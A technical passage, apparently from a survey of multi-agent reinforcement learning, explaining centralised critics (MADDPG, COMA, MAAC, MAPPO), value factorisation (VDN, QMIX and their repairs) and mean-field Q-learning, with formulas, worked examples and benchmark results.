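MADDPG did better in every row, but the size of the gain depended on the task. In communication, the listener cannot succeed without the speaker, and the central critic more than doubled the success rate. In navigation, each robot already observes nearly everything, and MADDPG brought the robots only slightly closer to the landmarks. It reduced collisions by 44 per cent in a team of three but only 14 per cent in a team of six. In physical deception, however, the advantage grew with team size. The navigation and predator-prey results come from only three training runs each, so small differences there mean little.

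None of these tasks had more than six learning agents, so the experiments show that a central critic helps small teams but provide almost no evidence about large ones. The paper's warning about larger teams comes from its coin-flip argument, in which a useful learning signal appears with probability 0.5ᴺ. Lowe and colleagues did not test whether MADDPG overcomes that problem as N grows.

MADDPG can also be trained with ensembles, in which each agent has two or three policies and picks one at random for each episode, so that its opponents cannot adapt to a single style of play. In a keep-away game, adversaries with ensembles held the goal for 8.35 frames against single-policy agents, while single-policy adversaries held it for 7.74 frames against agents with ensembles. Each extra policy adds another network to train, so the added robustness requires more computation.

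### COMA: one critic and a counterfactual baseline

MADDPG does not address credit assignment. When the team shares a reward, all the critics learn to predict the same number. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) proposed COMA for this case at about the same time as MADDPG. COMA trains a single critic for the team and compares each agent's action with what would have happened if only that agent had acted differently.

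For agent i, the algorithm computes

Aᵢ = Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) − Σ πᵢ(a | hᵢ) Q(s, a₁, …, a, …, a_N)

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a, which replace aᵢ while the other actions stay fixed, and hᵢ is what the agent has observed and done so far. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. If Aᵢ is positive, the update makes the action more likely.

In the earlier credit assignment example, A moved towards its landmark while B and C moved away from theirs, and the update discouraged all three moves, including A's good one. Suppose that, with B's and C's moves fixed, the critic's value is −10.1 for A's actual move, −10.3 for the opposite move and −10.2 for each of the other three. If A was equally likely to choose any of the five, the baseline is their average, −10.2. A's advantage is then +0.1, so the update encourages its move even though the team did badly.

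The baseline does not bias the gradient, because it does not depend on agent i's action. The agent's action probabilities always add up to one, so raising some lowers others, and the baseline's effect on the gradient averages to zero.

For ten robots with five actions each, a critic with one output per joint action would need 9.8 million outputs. COMA's critic needs only five, because it takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated. A single pass through the network gives all the action values needed for the baseline. For cooperative navigation with N robots, an input with the state (6N numbers), the agent's own observation (6N), the teammates' actions (5N − 5) and an agent ID (N) has 18N − 5 numbers, or 535 for thirty robots.

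Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in the video game StarCraft, on four battles with three to five units a side, and gave each unit a short field of view. COMA won 87, 81, 82 and 47 per cent of games on average, while independent actor-critic learners won at best 56, 63, 57 and 27 per cent. In the hardest battle, which mixed two types of unit, a simple hand-written rule won 63 per cent of games, compared with COMA's 47 per cent.

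The paper also reports that splitting up the critic did not help with larger teams, because the bottleneck was the difficulty of exploring together. A critic can have few enough weights to train and still have nothing useful to learn from if the team never finds a good joint action.

COMA needs a shared reward, and it probably works best when all agents have similar sets of actions. Foerster and colleagues tested it only with discrete actions, but they say it extends easily to continuous ones. Errors in the learned critic also directly affect the comparison between an agent's actions. In a later benchmark, cited in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), MADDPG and QMIX clearly outperformed COMA.

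### The attention critic

MADDPG's critic joins everyone's observations and actions into one long list. Iqbal and Sha replaced the list with a weighted average. In their method, MAAC, a small network turns each agent's observation and action into a short code eⱼ of fixed length. The critic for agent i is

Qᵢ = fᵢ(eᵢ, xᵢ), with xᵢ = Σ αⱼ vⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents, vⱼ is a transformed version of agent j's code and the weights αⱼ add up to one. The weights come from a learned score of how relevant agent j is to agent i at that moment. If two teammates score 2 and 0, their weights are e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12. The method does this four times in parallel with different learned scores, and all agents share the weights that compute them.

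The vector xᵢ has the same length for three teammates or thirty, so fᵢ does not grow with the team. The number of encoders grows with the team, and in cooperative navigation each encoder takes in 6N + 5 numbers. Thirty encoders with 64 units each have about 355,000 first-layer weights in total, as many as one of MADDPG's thirty critics. The algorithm also compares every pair of agents, 870 ordered pairs for thirty robots, but each comparison takes little computation because the codes are short.

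Like MADDPG, MAAC lets agents have different rewards and actions. It adds a baseline like COMA's, and it avoids the stale-action problem in step 4 by drawing teammates' actions from their current policies.

Iqbal and Sha compared MAAC with a version of MADDPG that used the same learning algorithm and about the same number of parameters. In one task, "hunters" collect treasure and carry it to "banks" of the right colour. MAAC outperformed MADDPG by 17 per cent with 4 agents, 98 per cent with 8 and 208 per cent with 12. In another task, each rover must find a destination with guidance from one tower. MAAC's performance held steady as the researchers added rover-tower pairs, while MADDPG's fell. The rovers' critics in MAAC learned to put most of their weight on the right tower without being instructed to.

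Attention explains only part of this. A version with fixed, equal weights did about as well on the treasure task, and in cooperative navigation it scored −1.76, against −1.74 for learned weights and −2.09 for MADDPG. When every teammate matters about equally, most of the benefit seems to come from compressing information about the team into a short summary. Learned weights helped when one particular teammate held the information an agent needed. The largest team tested had 12 agents, so it is unclear how well the method scales beyond that.

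Some successors use attention in the actor as well as the critic. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025), every agent's output depends on all the actor's parameters, and the paper notes that there is no obvious way to split the model into a separate policy for each agent. The method therefore gives up the decentralised execution that MADDPG was designed to keep.

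### MAPPO: a critic that ignores actions

MAPPO, from Yu and colleagues, drops the actions from the critic's input. The critic estimates V(s), the total future reward from a situation under the current policies, and the algorithm judges the actions by whether the rewards that followed exceeded that estimate. MAPPO updates the policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a single-agent method that limits how much each update can change an action's probability.

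Leaving out the actions brings back the moving target, since V changes whenever any teammate's policy does. MAPPO limits the problem by training on fresh experience and discarding it after a few passes. Yu and colleagues found that performance dropped when they reused the same data too often. They suggest this is due to non-stationarity, since fewer passes limit how much the policies change at once.

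MAPPO's critic does not solve credit assignment either. Foerster and colleagues warned in 2017 that this kind of critic gives each agent a very noisy signal when there are many agents, and in their StarCraft tests, agents trained with one won fewer games than COMA in all four battles. MAPPO still performs well, probably in part because of careful engineering. Yu and colleagues rescale the critic's targets, keep updates small and use large batches, which average out some of the noise from teammates.

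The critic's input mattered a great deal. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which the learners control 2 to 27 units, joining all the agents' observations, as MADDPG does, was "ineffective", particularly with many agents. Giving the critic a global state plus the agent's own observation worked much better. In the 27-unit battle, removing duplicate features from this input raised MAPPO's median win rate from 85.9 to 93.8 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent for IPPO and 39.1 per cent for QMIX. But IPPO, which has no central critic, came close to MAPPO on most other maps, so the central critic often added little.

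Much of MAPPO's performance comes from parameter sharing, which means training one actor and one critic for all agents that have the same observation and action spaces. In a battle of six units against eight, the win rate fell from 88.3 to 11.4 per cent when each agent had its own networks. Yu and colleagues tested only shared rewards and discrete actions, and nearly all their tasks had agents with matching observation and action spaces. Their results therefore support MAPPO for teams of similar agents but provide little evidence about mixed teams.

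The table compares the four designs on cooperative navigation with 64 units in the first layer. The COMA and MAPPO entries apply when the designer supplies the state as a compact list of 6N numbers.

| Method | Critic networks | Input to each | First-layer weights, 3 robots | First-layer weights, 30 robots | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | N | N(6N + 5) | 13,248 | 10,656,000 | Any |
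| COMA | 1 | 18N − 5 | 3,136 | 34,240 | Shared |
| MAAC | N, with shared attention | 6N + 5 per encoder | 4,416 | 355,200 | Any |
| MAPPO | 1 | 12N | 2,304 | 23,040 | Shared |

If MAPPO's critic receives all the observations joined together, as in Yu and colleagues' navigation tests, the last figure rises to 345,600. The weight counts also slightly understate how much computation the single critics need, because COMA runs its critic once for each agent, as does MAPPO when the input differs between agents. Their computing time still grows with N², though from a much lower base than MADDPG's.

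### Where MADDPG stands now

MADDPG is now used mainly as a baseline, a teaching example and a starting point for new methods. OpenAI has archived the original code and expects no updates, according to the notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (MADDPG)*. Current libraries such as CleanMARL have their own versions, and the Farama Foundation's *AgileRL* tutorial uses MADDPG to train agents on the arcade game Space Invaders. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) still describes it as a prominent algorithm with successful applications in transport.

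Researchers also keep modifying MADDPG. Bolliger (2025), in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, removed the central training and reported comparable results with less computation. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning via Action Inference and Importance Sampling* (2026) is a more recent extension. Jensen and Goppelsroeder limited each critic to the nearest agents. Their reimplementation of standard MADDPG also earned more reward than the original code on a predator-prey task, which they attribute mainly to more random exploration at the start of training. Older published scores may therefore be lower than MADDPG can achieve.

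MADDPG is now a less obvious choice for a new project with a large team. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) compared it conceptually with QMIX and MAPPO, noted that its training becomes more erratic and more sensitive to settings as agents are added, and chose IPPO instead. MADDPG's remaining advantage is that it handles continuous actions, conflicting rewards and agents with different action spaces without modification, as long as the team is small.

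## Splitting the team's value into one value per agent: VDN and QMIX

Factored-value methods give each agent a Q-function instead of the separate policy and critic that MADDPG gives it. Each agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and during training the algorithm combines the agents' individual values into one value for the team. The two best-known methods are VDN (value-decomposition networks), which adds the individual values, and QMIX, which combines them more flexibly.

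### The consistency condition

A Q-function for the whole team would identify the best joint action, but the team could not easily use it. Finding it means searching all the combinations of actions, and a robot that has only its own observations cannot do that search at all. Both difficulties disappear if the team value Q_tot and the agents' own values satisfy

argmax Q_tot(**τ**, **a**) = ( argmax Q₁(τ₁, a₁), …, argmax Q_N(τ_N, a_N) )

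Here τᵢ is everything agent i has observed and done so far, **τ** and **a** list the histories and actions of the whole team, and argmax picks the action with the highest value. The condition requires the best joint action to consist of each agent's own best action. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) builds QMIX on this condition, which later papers call Individual-Global-Max (IGM).

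After training, each robot consults only its own values, and together they take the joint action that a central controller would have chosen from Q_tot. The condition also makes the maximum in each Q-learning update quick to find. With five values per robot, the search checks 50 numbers instead of 9.8 million for ten robots, and 150 instead of 5³⁰ for thirty, so it grows linearly with N instead of exponentially. The condition does not guarantee that Q_tot is accurate, and most of the later work on these methods deals with that problem.

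### VDN: adding the values up

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, met the condition in the simplest way:

Q_tot(**τ**, **a**) = Q₁(τ₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(τ_N, a_N)

Each term depends on one agent's action, so the sum is largest when every term is.

The agents learn only from the team reward. Suppose three robots value their chosen moves at −3, −4 and −2, so their sum, Q_tot, is −9. The reward is −1 and the robots' best next values add up to −8, so the target is −1 + 0.95 × (−8) = −8.6. The error is 0.4, and all three networks receive the same upward push, regardless of which robot deserved the credit.

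VDN learns to assign credit to each agent only over many updates. In the earlier points game, where the team scores one point for each agent that chooses 1, VDN can fit every round exactly by valuing that choice at 1 and the alternative at 0. As the teammates' values become accurate, the sum accounts for their choices, and the noise that grew with N − 1 fades from each agent's update. An agent's values mean little on their own, since adding 5 to all of robot A's values and subtracting 5 from all of B's changes neither the total nor either robot's choice.

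Sunehag and colleagues compared VDN with independent learners and with a central controller on two-player maze tasks, where each agent saw only a small part of the maze. The central controller often produced a lazy agent, because once one player had learned something useful, the other player's exploration lowered the team reward. VDN did much better than both alternatives, and better still with shared weights, role labels and communication between the networks. The tests used only two players, so they did not measure how VDN handles large teams.

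VDN's sum is exact when the team reward splits into parts that each depend on one agent. The distance reward in cooperative navigation doesn't split this way, because it counts only the nearest robot to each landmark. A second robot on the same landmark adds nothing to the reward, but VDN has to give its move the same value whether or not a teammate is already there, unless the robot's own observations show the teammate.

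### QMIX: mixing with non-negative weights

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, pointed out that a sum is stricter than the consistency condition requires. It is enough that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This holds because switching one agent to its own highest-valued action raises its Q value or leaves it unchanged, so Q_tot cannot fall. Starting from any joint action, we can switch all N agents this way, one at a time, without lowering Q_tot. No joint action can therefore have a higher Q_tot than the one in which every agent takes its own highest-valued action.

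QMIX has three kinds of network. The 2020 version works as follows:

1. An agent network produces one value for each of the agent's actions. It takes the latest observation, the agent's previous action and an agent ID, and has a recurrent layer of 64 units that serves as memory. All agents share its weights.
2. A mixing network takes the N values of the chosen actions, **q**, and computes Q_tot = **w**₂ · ELU(W₁**q** + **b**₁) + b₂. The hidden layer has 32 units, and ELU is a function that always increases.
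3. Hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network, read the full state and produce W₁, **w**₂, **b**₁ and b₂. Taking absolute values keeps W₁ and **w**₂ from going negative, while the two bias terms can have any sign.

QMIX feeds the state into hypernetworks so that Q_tot can rise or fall as any number in the state increases. If the state went into the mixing network alongside **q**, the non-negative weights would prevent this, and increasing a robot's x-coordinate could never lower Q_tot. The mixing network uses ELU because the more common ReLU function outputs zero for negative inputs. Agents' values are often negative, so ReLU could cut off the learning signal to every agent.

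Training minimises the squared error (y − Q_tot)², summed over a batch, where y = r + γ max Q̄_tot and the bar marks a slowly updated copy of the networks. To compute the maximum, the copied mixing network combines each agent's highest next value. Rashid and colleagues kept the last 5,000 episodes in a replay buffer and drew batches of 32.

The correction passed to agent i's network is the shared error multiplied by the slope ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ. If the slope is 2 for robot A and 0.1 for robot C in some state, A's network receives a correction twenty times as large as C's. QMIX can therefore assign credit differently from one state to the next, while VDN fixes every slope at 1.

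### Where the number of agents enters

The first mixing layer, W₁, has one row of 32 weights per agent, so it has 96 weights for three robots and 960 for thirty. A mixing network built for three robots has no row for a fourth, although some later mixers use attention to avoid this limit.

The hypernetwork that produces W₁ is larger. It takes the state as input, has 64 hidden units and outputs 32N numbers. If the state in cooperative navigation is a compact list of 6N numbers, this hypernetwork has 6N × 64 + 64 × 32N = 2,432N weights, not counting biases. That is 7,296 for three robots and 72,960 for thirty, a tenfold increase. The same change in team size multiplies the number of weights in the first layers of MADDPG's critics by 800.

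The state can grow faster than the team. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) lists the state sizes for several StarCraft battles. The state has 98 numbers for five units against six enemies, and 1,170 for 27 units against 30. Most of the larger state, 27 × 36 = 972 numbers, records which of 36 possible actions each unit took last, and each extra enemy adds another possible attack. On the same hardware, a million steps of QMIX training took 119 minutes with ten learning units and 237 minutes with 27. Part of that time was spent running the game.

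### What a sum or a monotonic mixture cannot represent

Two small games show what each method can express. In each game, two agents each choose A or B once and receive the same payoff, shown in the table. The fits minimize squared error, with all four joint actions weighted equally.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Game 1 payoff | VDN's best fit | Game 2 payoff | QMIX's best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
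| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 |

VDN cannot represent game 1. Because VDN adds the agents' values, the values of (A, A) and (B, B) must have the same total as those of (A, B) and (B, A): both totals contain each agent's value for A and for B once. But the payoffs total 0 + 8 = 8 and 1 + 1 = 2. QMIX can represent the game exactly. If each agent's value is 0 for A and 1 for B, an increasing mixing function, as the condition requires, can turn the sums 0, 1 and 2 into the payoffs 0, 1 and 8.

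VDN still picks the right joint action in game 1, but it estimates the payoff as 6.5 instead of 8, which can cause a mistake elsewhere. Rashid and colleagues showed this by adding an earlier step in which agent 1 chooses between game 1 and a game that always pays 7. VDN chose the game that pays 7, while QMIX valued the options correctly and earned 8. The agents acted completely at random during training, so both methods had tried every option, and the difference came from the values each method could represent.

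Neither method can represent game 2. Agent 1 should choose A if agent 2 chooses A, since a payoff of 2 is higher than 1, and B if agent 2 chooses B. But both methods give each agent a single ranking of its actions, which cannot depend on what a teammate does at the same moment. QMIX has to estimate all three lower payoffs as 1.33, though in this game it still finds the best joint action and that action's correct value.

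The same is true of the two-robot, two-landmark problem, where the team earns 1 if the robots choose different landmarks and 0 otherwise. QMIX's best fit gives one of the good joint actions its true value of 1 and the other three joint actions 1/3 each. The robots still coordinate on the first good joint action, although the fit undervalues the second.

In other games, QMIX can give up a good joint action because valuing it correctly would mean misvaluing many bad ones. Suppose two agents have three actions each, and the team earns 8 if both choose A, −15 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The best monotonic fit that prefers (A, A) has a squared error of 450. A fit of −10.4 whenever anyone chooses A and 0 otherwise has an error of 423, so the agents settle for 0. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument with a penalty of −12, claiming that QMIX's best fit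 is −12 whenever anyone chooses A. But that fit has an error of 400, while a monotonic fit of 8 for (A, A) and −6 for the other eight joint actions has an error of 288 and picks the right action.

An agent with limited observations may rank its actions wrongly if it cannot tell from its own history which is better. The mixing network cannot correct the ranking, even though the network depends on the full state.

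### Repairs: Weighted QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX

Weighted QMIX keeps QMIX's networks but changes how much each error counts. In the simplest version, errors on the best joint action get full weight and errors on all others get a small weight α. In the −15 game with α = 0.1, the fit that ranks (A, A) highest has an error of 45, and every fit that ranks another joint action highest has a larger error. Rashid and colleagues proved that the weighted fit always finds the best joint action if α is small enough, in an idealised setting without neural networks.

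In practice nobody knows the best joint action in advance, so a second version gives full weight to any joint action that QMIX currently undervalues, since it might be the best. Weighted QMIX also trains an unrestricted second value function with its own agent networks and mixer, which roughly doubles the number of networks used in training. QMIX selects the next joint action and the second function evaluates it, which avoids searching all the combinations.

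QTRAN also learns an unrestricted team value, alongside a VDN-style sum. The sum has to equal the unrestricted value at the joint action the sum ranks highest, and be at least as high everywhere else. This guarantees that the chosen joint action is also best under the unrestricted value. Enforcing this exactly would take one constraint per joint action, which brings back the exponential growth that VDN avoids. QTRAN instead penalises violations, and these penalties are hard to optimise. Rashid and colleagues tested it on three StarCraft battles for their 2020 paper, found that it barely beat independent learners on relatively easy ones, and did not test it further.

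QPLEX splits each agent's value into Vᵢ, the value of its best action, and an advantage Aᵢ, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. Jo and colleagues give a formula that simplifies to

Q_tot = Σ Vᵢ + Σ λᵢ Aᵢ

where every λᵢ is positive and can depend on the whole joint action. Any departure from the individual best actions lowers the total, so the consistency condition holds. The λs can fit game 2 exactly. Let the Vs add up to 8 and let A have an advantage of −1 for both agents. A λ of 7 when one agent chooses A gives 8 − 7 = 1, and λs of 3 each when both do gives 8 − 6 = 2.

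A method that can represent the right values may still fail to learn them in training. *Weighted QMIX* tests eight predators on a task where a capture needs two of them and the team loses 2 points for a lone attempt. QMIX, MADDPG and QPLEX all failed, although QPLEX can represent the solution. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN. On a StarCraft battle that requires six units to block a narrow passage, however, Weighted QMIX did worse than plain QMIX until Rashid and colleagues redesigned the second value function.

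### Results on StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battles in StarCraft II, became the standard test for these methods. Each learning agent controls one unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. A unit can observe others within a radius of nine and shoot within six. Each unit has between 7 and 70 actions, and a mask blocks the invalid ones. The team shares a reward for damage, kills and victory. Rashid and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps to play 32 test battles without exploration, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives median win rates in per cent for eight of the battles and the average over all 14. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns alone from the team reward.

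| Learning team | Enemy | Agents | Unit types | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 |
| 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | The same | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 10 | 1 | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 |
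| 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | The same | 24 | 2 | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 |
| 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Average of all 14 battles | | | | 31 | 18 | 53 | 65 |

QMIX was the only method to win any games with 27 agents, but team size alone does not determine difficulty. Independent learners won 99 per cent of games with 24 agents, more than QMIX, and no method worked with six Zealots against 24 enemies. Rashid and colleagues suspect that exploration is the bottleneck in the hardest battles.

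Mixed teams show a similar pattern. QMIX's largest lead over VDN, 69 per cent to 1 per cent, came in the battle with three unit types, where a Medivac heals while the others attack. When the two sides had the same mix of Stalkers and Zealots, the lead was 13 percentage points, and with one extra enemy Zealot it disappeared. All of these units share one network and receive observations in the same format, so the results show that QMIX can train units with different abilities, but not whether it can train robots with entirely different sensors.

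QMIX's lead over VDN on SMAC seems to come mainly from mixing weights that depend on the state and from a two-layer form that is easier to train, rather than from the difference shown in the payoff tables. The 2018 paper concluded that non-linear mixing was necessary for consistent performance. But when Rashid and colleagues examined the trained mixing networks in 2020, they found that the mixture was close to linear at almost every step. They then removed the non-linearity while keeping both layers, and performance stayed about the same on two of the three battles and fell slightly on the other. A single linear layer, which can represent the same mixtures as two linear layers, did worse on the harder battles.

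### Where QMIX stands now

QMIX remains a common baseline, but newer methods beat it by wide margins on hard battles. Jo and colleagues tested six of the hardest SMAC battles with a well-tuned implementation and five training runs per method. QMIX won 43.9 per cent of games on average, while their own method, S2Q, won 73.4 per cent. Averaging their separate results for VDN and QPLEX over the same battles gives 31.5 and 41.9 per cent, so QPLEX's greater freedom did not help overall.

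S2Q trains three QMIX-style value functions. The first learns the best joint action, the second learns the best one remaining after the algorithm lowers that action's value, and the third repeats the process. During training, the agents agree on which of the three to follow, choosing the more valuable ones more often. This addresses a weakness in QMIX, whose agents explore independently. If two agents each have five actions and act at random 5 per cent of the time, they try a particular combination of two non-preferred actions about once in 10,000 steps. Three agents try a particular combination of three about once in a million steps.

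When Jo and colleagues kept S2Q's extra value functions but always followed the main one, the win rate fell to 55.2 per cent. When they instead removed the unrestricted value function and the weighting borrowed from Weighted QMIX, it was still 70.6 per cent. On these battles, poor exploration seems to hold QMIX back more than its limited representation does. S2Q increased training time per step by 8.4 per cent in the ten-unit battle with three unit types and by 3.5 per cent in the 27-unit battle. Its agents need to communicate during training but not afterwards.

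Factored values perform less well outside StarCraft. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms on cooperative tasks without opponents. The table includes MAPPO and MAA2C, a simpler method that also has a central critic. Higher scores are better. In foraging, agents must gather around food and collect it together. In the pressure-plate task, they must hold doors open for one another.

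| Task | Agents | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 12 × 12 grid | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Foraging, 20 × 20 grid | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Foraging, 25 × 25 grid | 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Cooperative navigation | 4 | −1,278 | −767 | −971 | −1,190 |
| Cooperative navigation | 8 | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,926 | −5,962 |
| Pressure plates | 4 | −211 | −652 | −136 | −282 |
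| Pressure plates | 6 | −3,462 | −5,184 | −494 | −547 |

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that factored-value methods settle on worse policies as teams grow. QPLEX is the clearest example. In navigation, it had the best score of all 11 algorithms with four agents and one of the worst with eight. The foraging comparison is harder to interpret, because the grids grew with the teams and food became harder to find. Papadopoulos and colleagues also mostly used published settings instead of tuning each algorithm for each task, which may have hurt some methods more than others. QMIX did very well in Cooperative Pong, where two agents play from images, scoring 199.6 against MAPPO's 13.2.

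Factored-value methods also take longer to train for the same number of steps, partly because they train repeatedly on a large store of old episodes. On the Navigation task, training took 15 hours on average with QMIX, 21 with QPLEX and three with MAPPO.

### Why QMIX needs a shared reward and discrete actions

QMIX learns one team value from one reward per step. If agents' rewards conflict, they have no single total to maximise. In the covert communication task, an action that is best for Alice, Bob and Eve together may not be best for any one of them.

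When agents' rewards differ without conflicting, a designer can add them up, but this changes the task and discards information. In the cooperative navigation step where A and B collide, they each receive −1.0 and C receives −0.5, so QMIX would train on the sum, −2.5. Each robot would then be trained to reduce everyone's collisions as well as its own, and the algorithm would have to infer which robots had collided, which the separate rewards already showed.

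VDN and QMIX need discrete actions because each agent's network outputs one value per action and the agent picks the action with the highest value (the argmax). A robot arm that can apply any force between −1 and 1 has infinitely many actions, so its network cannot output a value for each. COMIX, an extension of QMIX, searches for a good action by sampling candidates, keeping the best and sampling again near them. Rashid and colleagues report that it outperformed MADDPG on simulated robot control. Another option is to give MADDPG a critic factored like QMIX's. Each agent then has a policy that outputs its action directly, so it does not have to search for the maximum.

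## Replacing the other agents by their average: mean-field Q-learning

The mixing network in QMIX gains a row of weights for every added agent, and a MADDPG critic gains a block of inputs. Mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q) avoids this growth by giving each agent a Q-function that takes in the agent's own action and the average of its neighbours' actions. If there are five possible actions, the average is five numbers, however many neighbours the agent has. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo et al., 2018) introduced the method. The name comes from physics, where mean-field theory replaces the effects of many particles on one particle with a single average effect. Each agent learns from its own reward, so the method works with opponents as well as teammates.

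### From pairs of agents to one average

The full Q-function of agent i takes in the joint action **a** of everyone. The derivation starts by assuming that this value is an average over pairs:

Qᵢ(s, **a**) = (1/n) Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a_k)

where the sum runs over the agent's n neighbours k. The neighbours can be all the other agents or only those nearby.

Next, mean-field Q-learning represents each action as a list with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest. The mean action ā is the average of the neighbours' lists, so it gives the share of neighbours choosing each action. Each neighbour's action is the mean plus a deviation, a_k = ā + δ_k. If one neighbour chooses up and three choose down, the mean action is (0.25, 0.75). The neighbour that chose up deviates from it by (0.75, −0.75) and each of the others by (−0.25, 0.25). The four deviations add up to zero, as deviations from an average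 always do.

A Taylor expansion describes a smooth function near a point by its value, its slope and its curvature there. Expanding each pair's value around the mean action gives

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a_k) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + ∇Q · δ_k + ½ δ_k · ∇²Q · δ_k

where ∇Q is the slope at ā and ∇²Q is the curvature at some point between ā and a_k. The slope is the same for every neighbour, so averaging over the neighbours multiplies it by the sum of the deviations, which is zero. The slope term disappears and leaves

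Qᵢ(s, **a**) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + (1/2n) Σ R_k, with R_k = δ_k · ∇²Q · δ_k

MF-Q drops the last term, the remainder, and learns Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā).

Yang and colleagues show that each remainder R_k lies between −2M and 2M, where M limits how quickly the slope can change. This bound is the same for any number of neighbours. If the function curves upwards everywhere, every remainder is positive, so they cannot cancel, although Yang and colleagues argue that the remainders of similar neighbours tend to.

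With discrete actions, however, the remainder can be made exactly zero. The value of a pair is defined only when the neighbour takes one definite action, so one can join those points with straight lines, which have no curvature. All the error then comes from the assumption about pairs. It leaves out effects that need two neighbours to act together, and it uses the same function for every neighbour, so it ignores which neighbour did what. A neural network that receives ā can recover some of the joint effects by learning nonlinear functions of it, such as a penalty that begins when half the neighbours move to the same place. But no function of ā can recover which neighbour did what.

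In a team of thirty robots with five actions each, one robot's 29 teammates have about 1.9 × 10²⁰ possible joint actions but only 40,920 possible mean actions. Averaging the actions does not shorten the observations, which in *Simple Spread* still grow with the size of the team.

### The update and one worked step

After each step, the algorithm applies

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + α [ rᵢ + γ vᵢ(s′) ]

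Here vᵢ(s′) is the agent's expected value in the next state under all agents' current policies, where ordinary Q-learning would use a maximum. Agents follow a Boltzmann policy, which picks higher-valued actions more often, and a temperature setting controls how random it is.

This is circular, because each agent's choice depends on its neighbours' mean action, and their choices depend on the mean actions around them. MF-Q breaks the circle by having each agent choose using the previous mean action. The agents then compute the new mean actions and can repeat the two steps until their choices settle. The replay buffer stores the mean actions along with the states, actions and rewards.

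Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a 3 by 3 grid whose opposite edges join up, so that every agent has four neighbours. Each agent chooses up or down and earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one, two, three or four neighbours make the same choice. The game has no states and lasts one step, so the γ term is absent. Suppose all four neighbours choose down and the agent chooses down too. It earns 2. If its old estimate was 0.82 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is

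0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) = 0.938

and further repeats bring it closer to 2. The agent's table needs only ten entries, for two actions of its own and five possible shares of neighbours choosing up. A table over the joint actions of all nine agents would need 512. This game also fits the assumption about pairs exactly: if a matching neighbour counts as +2 and any other as −2, the average over four neighbours is the reward.

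Mean-field actor-critic (MF-AC) uses the same Q-function as a critic and trains a separate policy network with it.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues proved that, in a game with finitely many states, MF-Q's estimates converge to the Nash Q-values, the values that result when everyone plays a Nash equilibrium. The routine conditions are that rewards are bounded, the agents keep trying every action in every state, and their policies gradually become greedy.

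The demanding condition concerns stage games, the one-shot games that the agents face in each state, with their current Q-values as payoffs. In every stage game that comes up during training, the Nash equilibrium must be either a global optimum, where every agent gets the most it could get from any joint behaviour, or a saddle point, where no agent gains by switching alone and none loses if the others switch.

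Some simple games fail this test. Suppose robots A and B each choose one of two landmarks. A robot earns 2 for covering the left one alone and 1 for covering the right one alone, and both earn nothing if they choose the same one. A going left and B going right is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a global optimum, because B would earn more if they swapped, and it is not a saddle point, because A's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if B switched to the left. The game's other equilibria fail too. The condition must also hold early in training, when the payoffs are still poor estimates. Yang and colleagues call it a strong constraint and say that in practice MF-Q seemed to converge without it.

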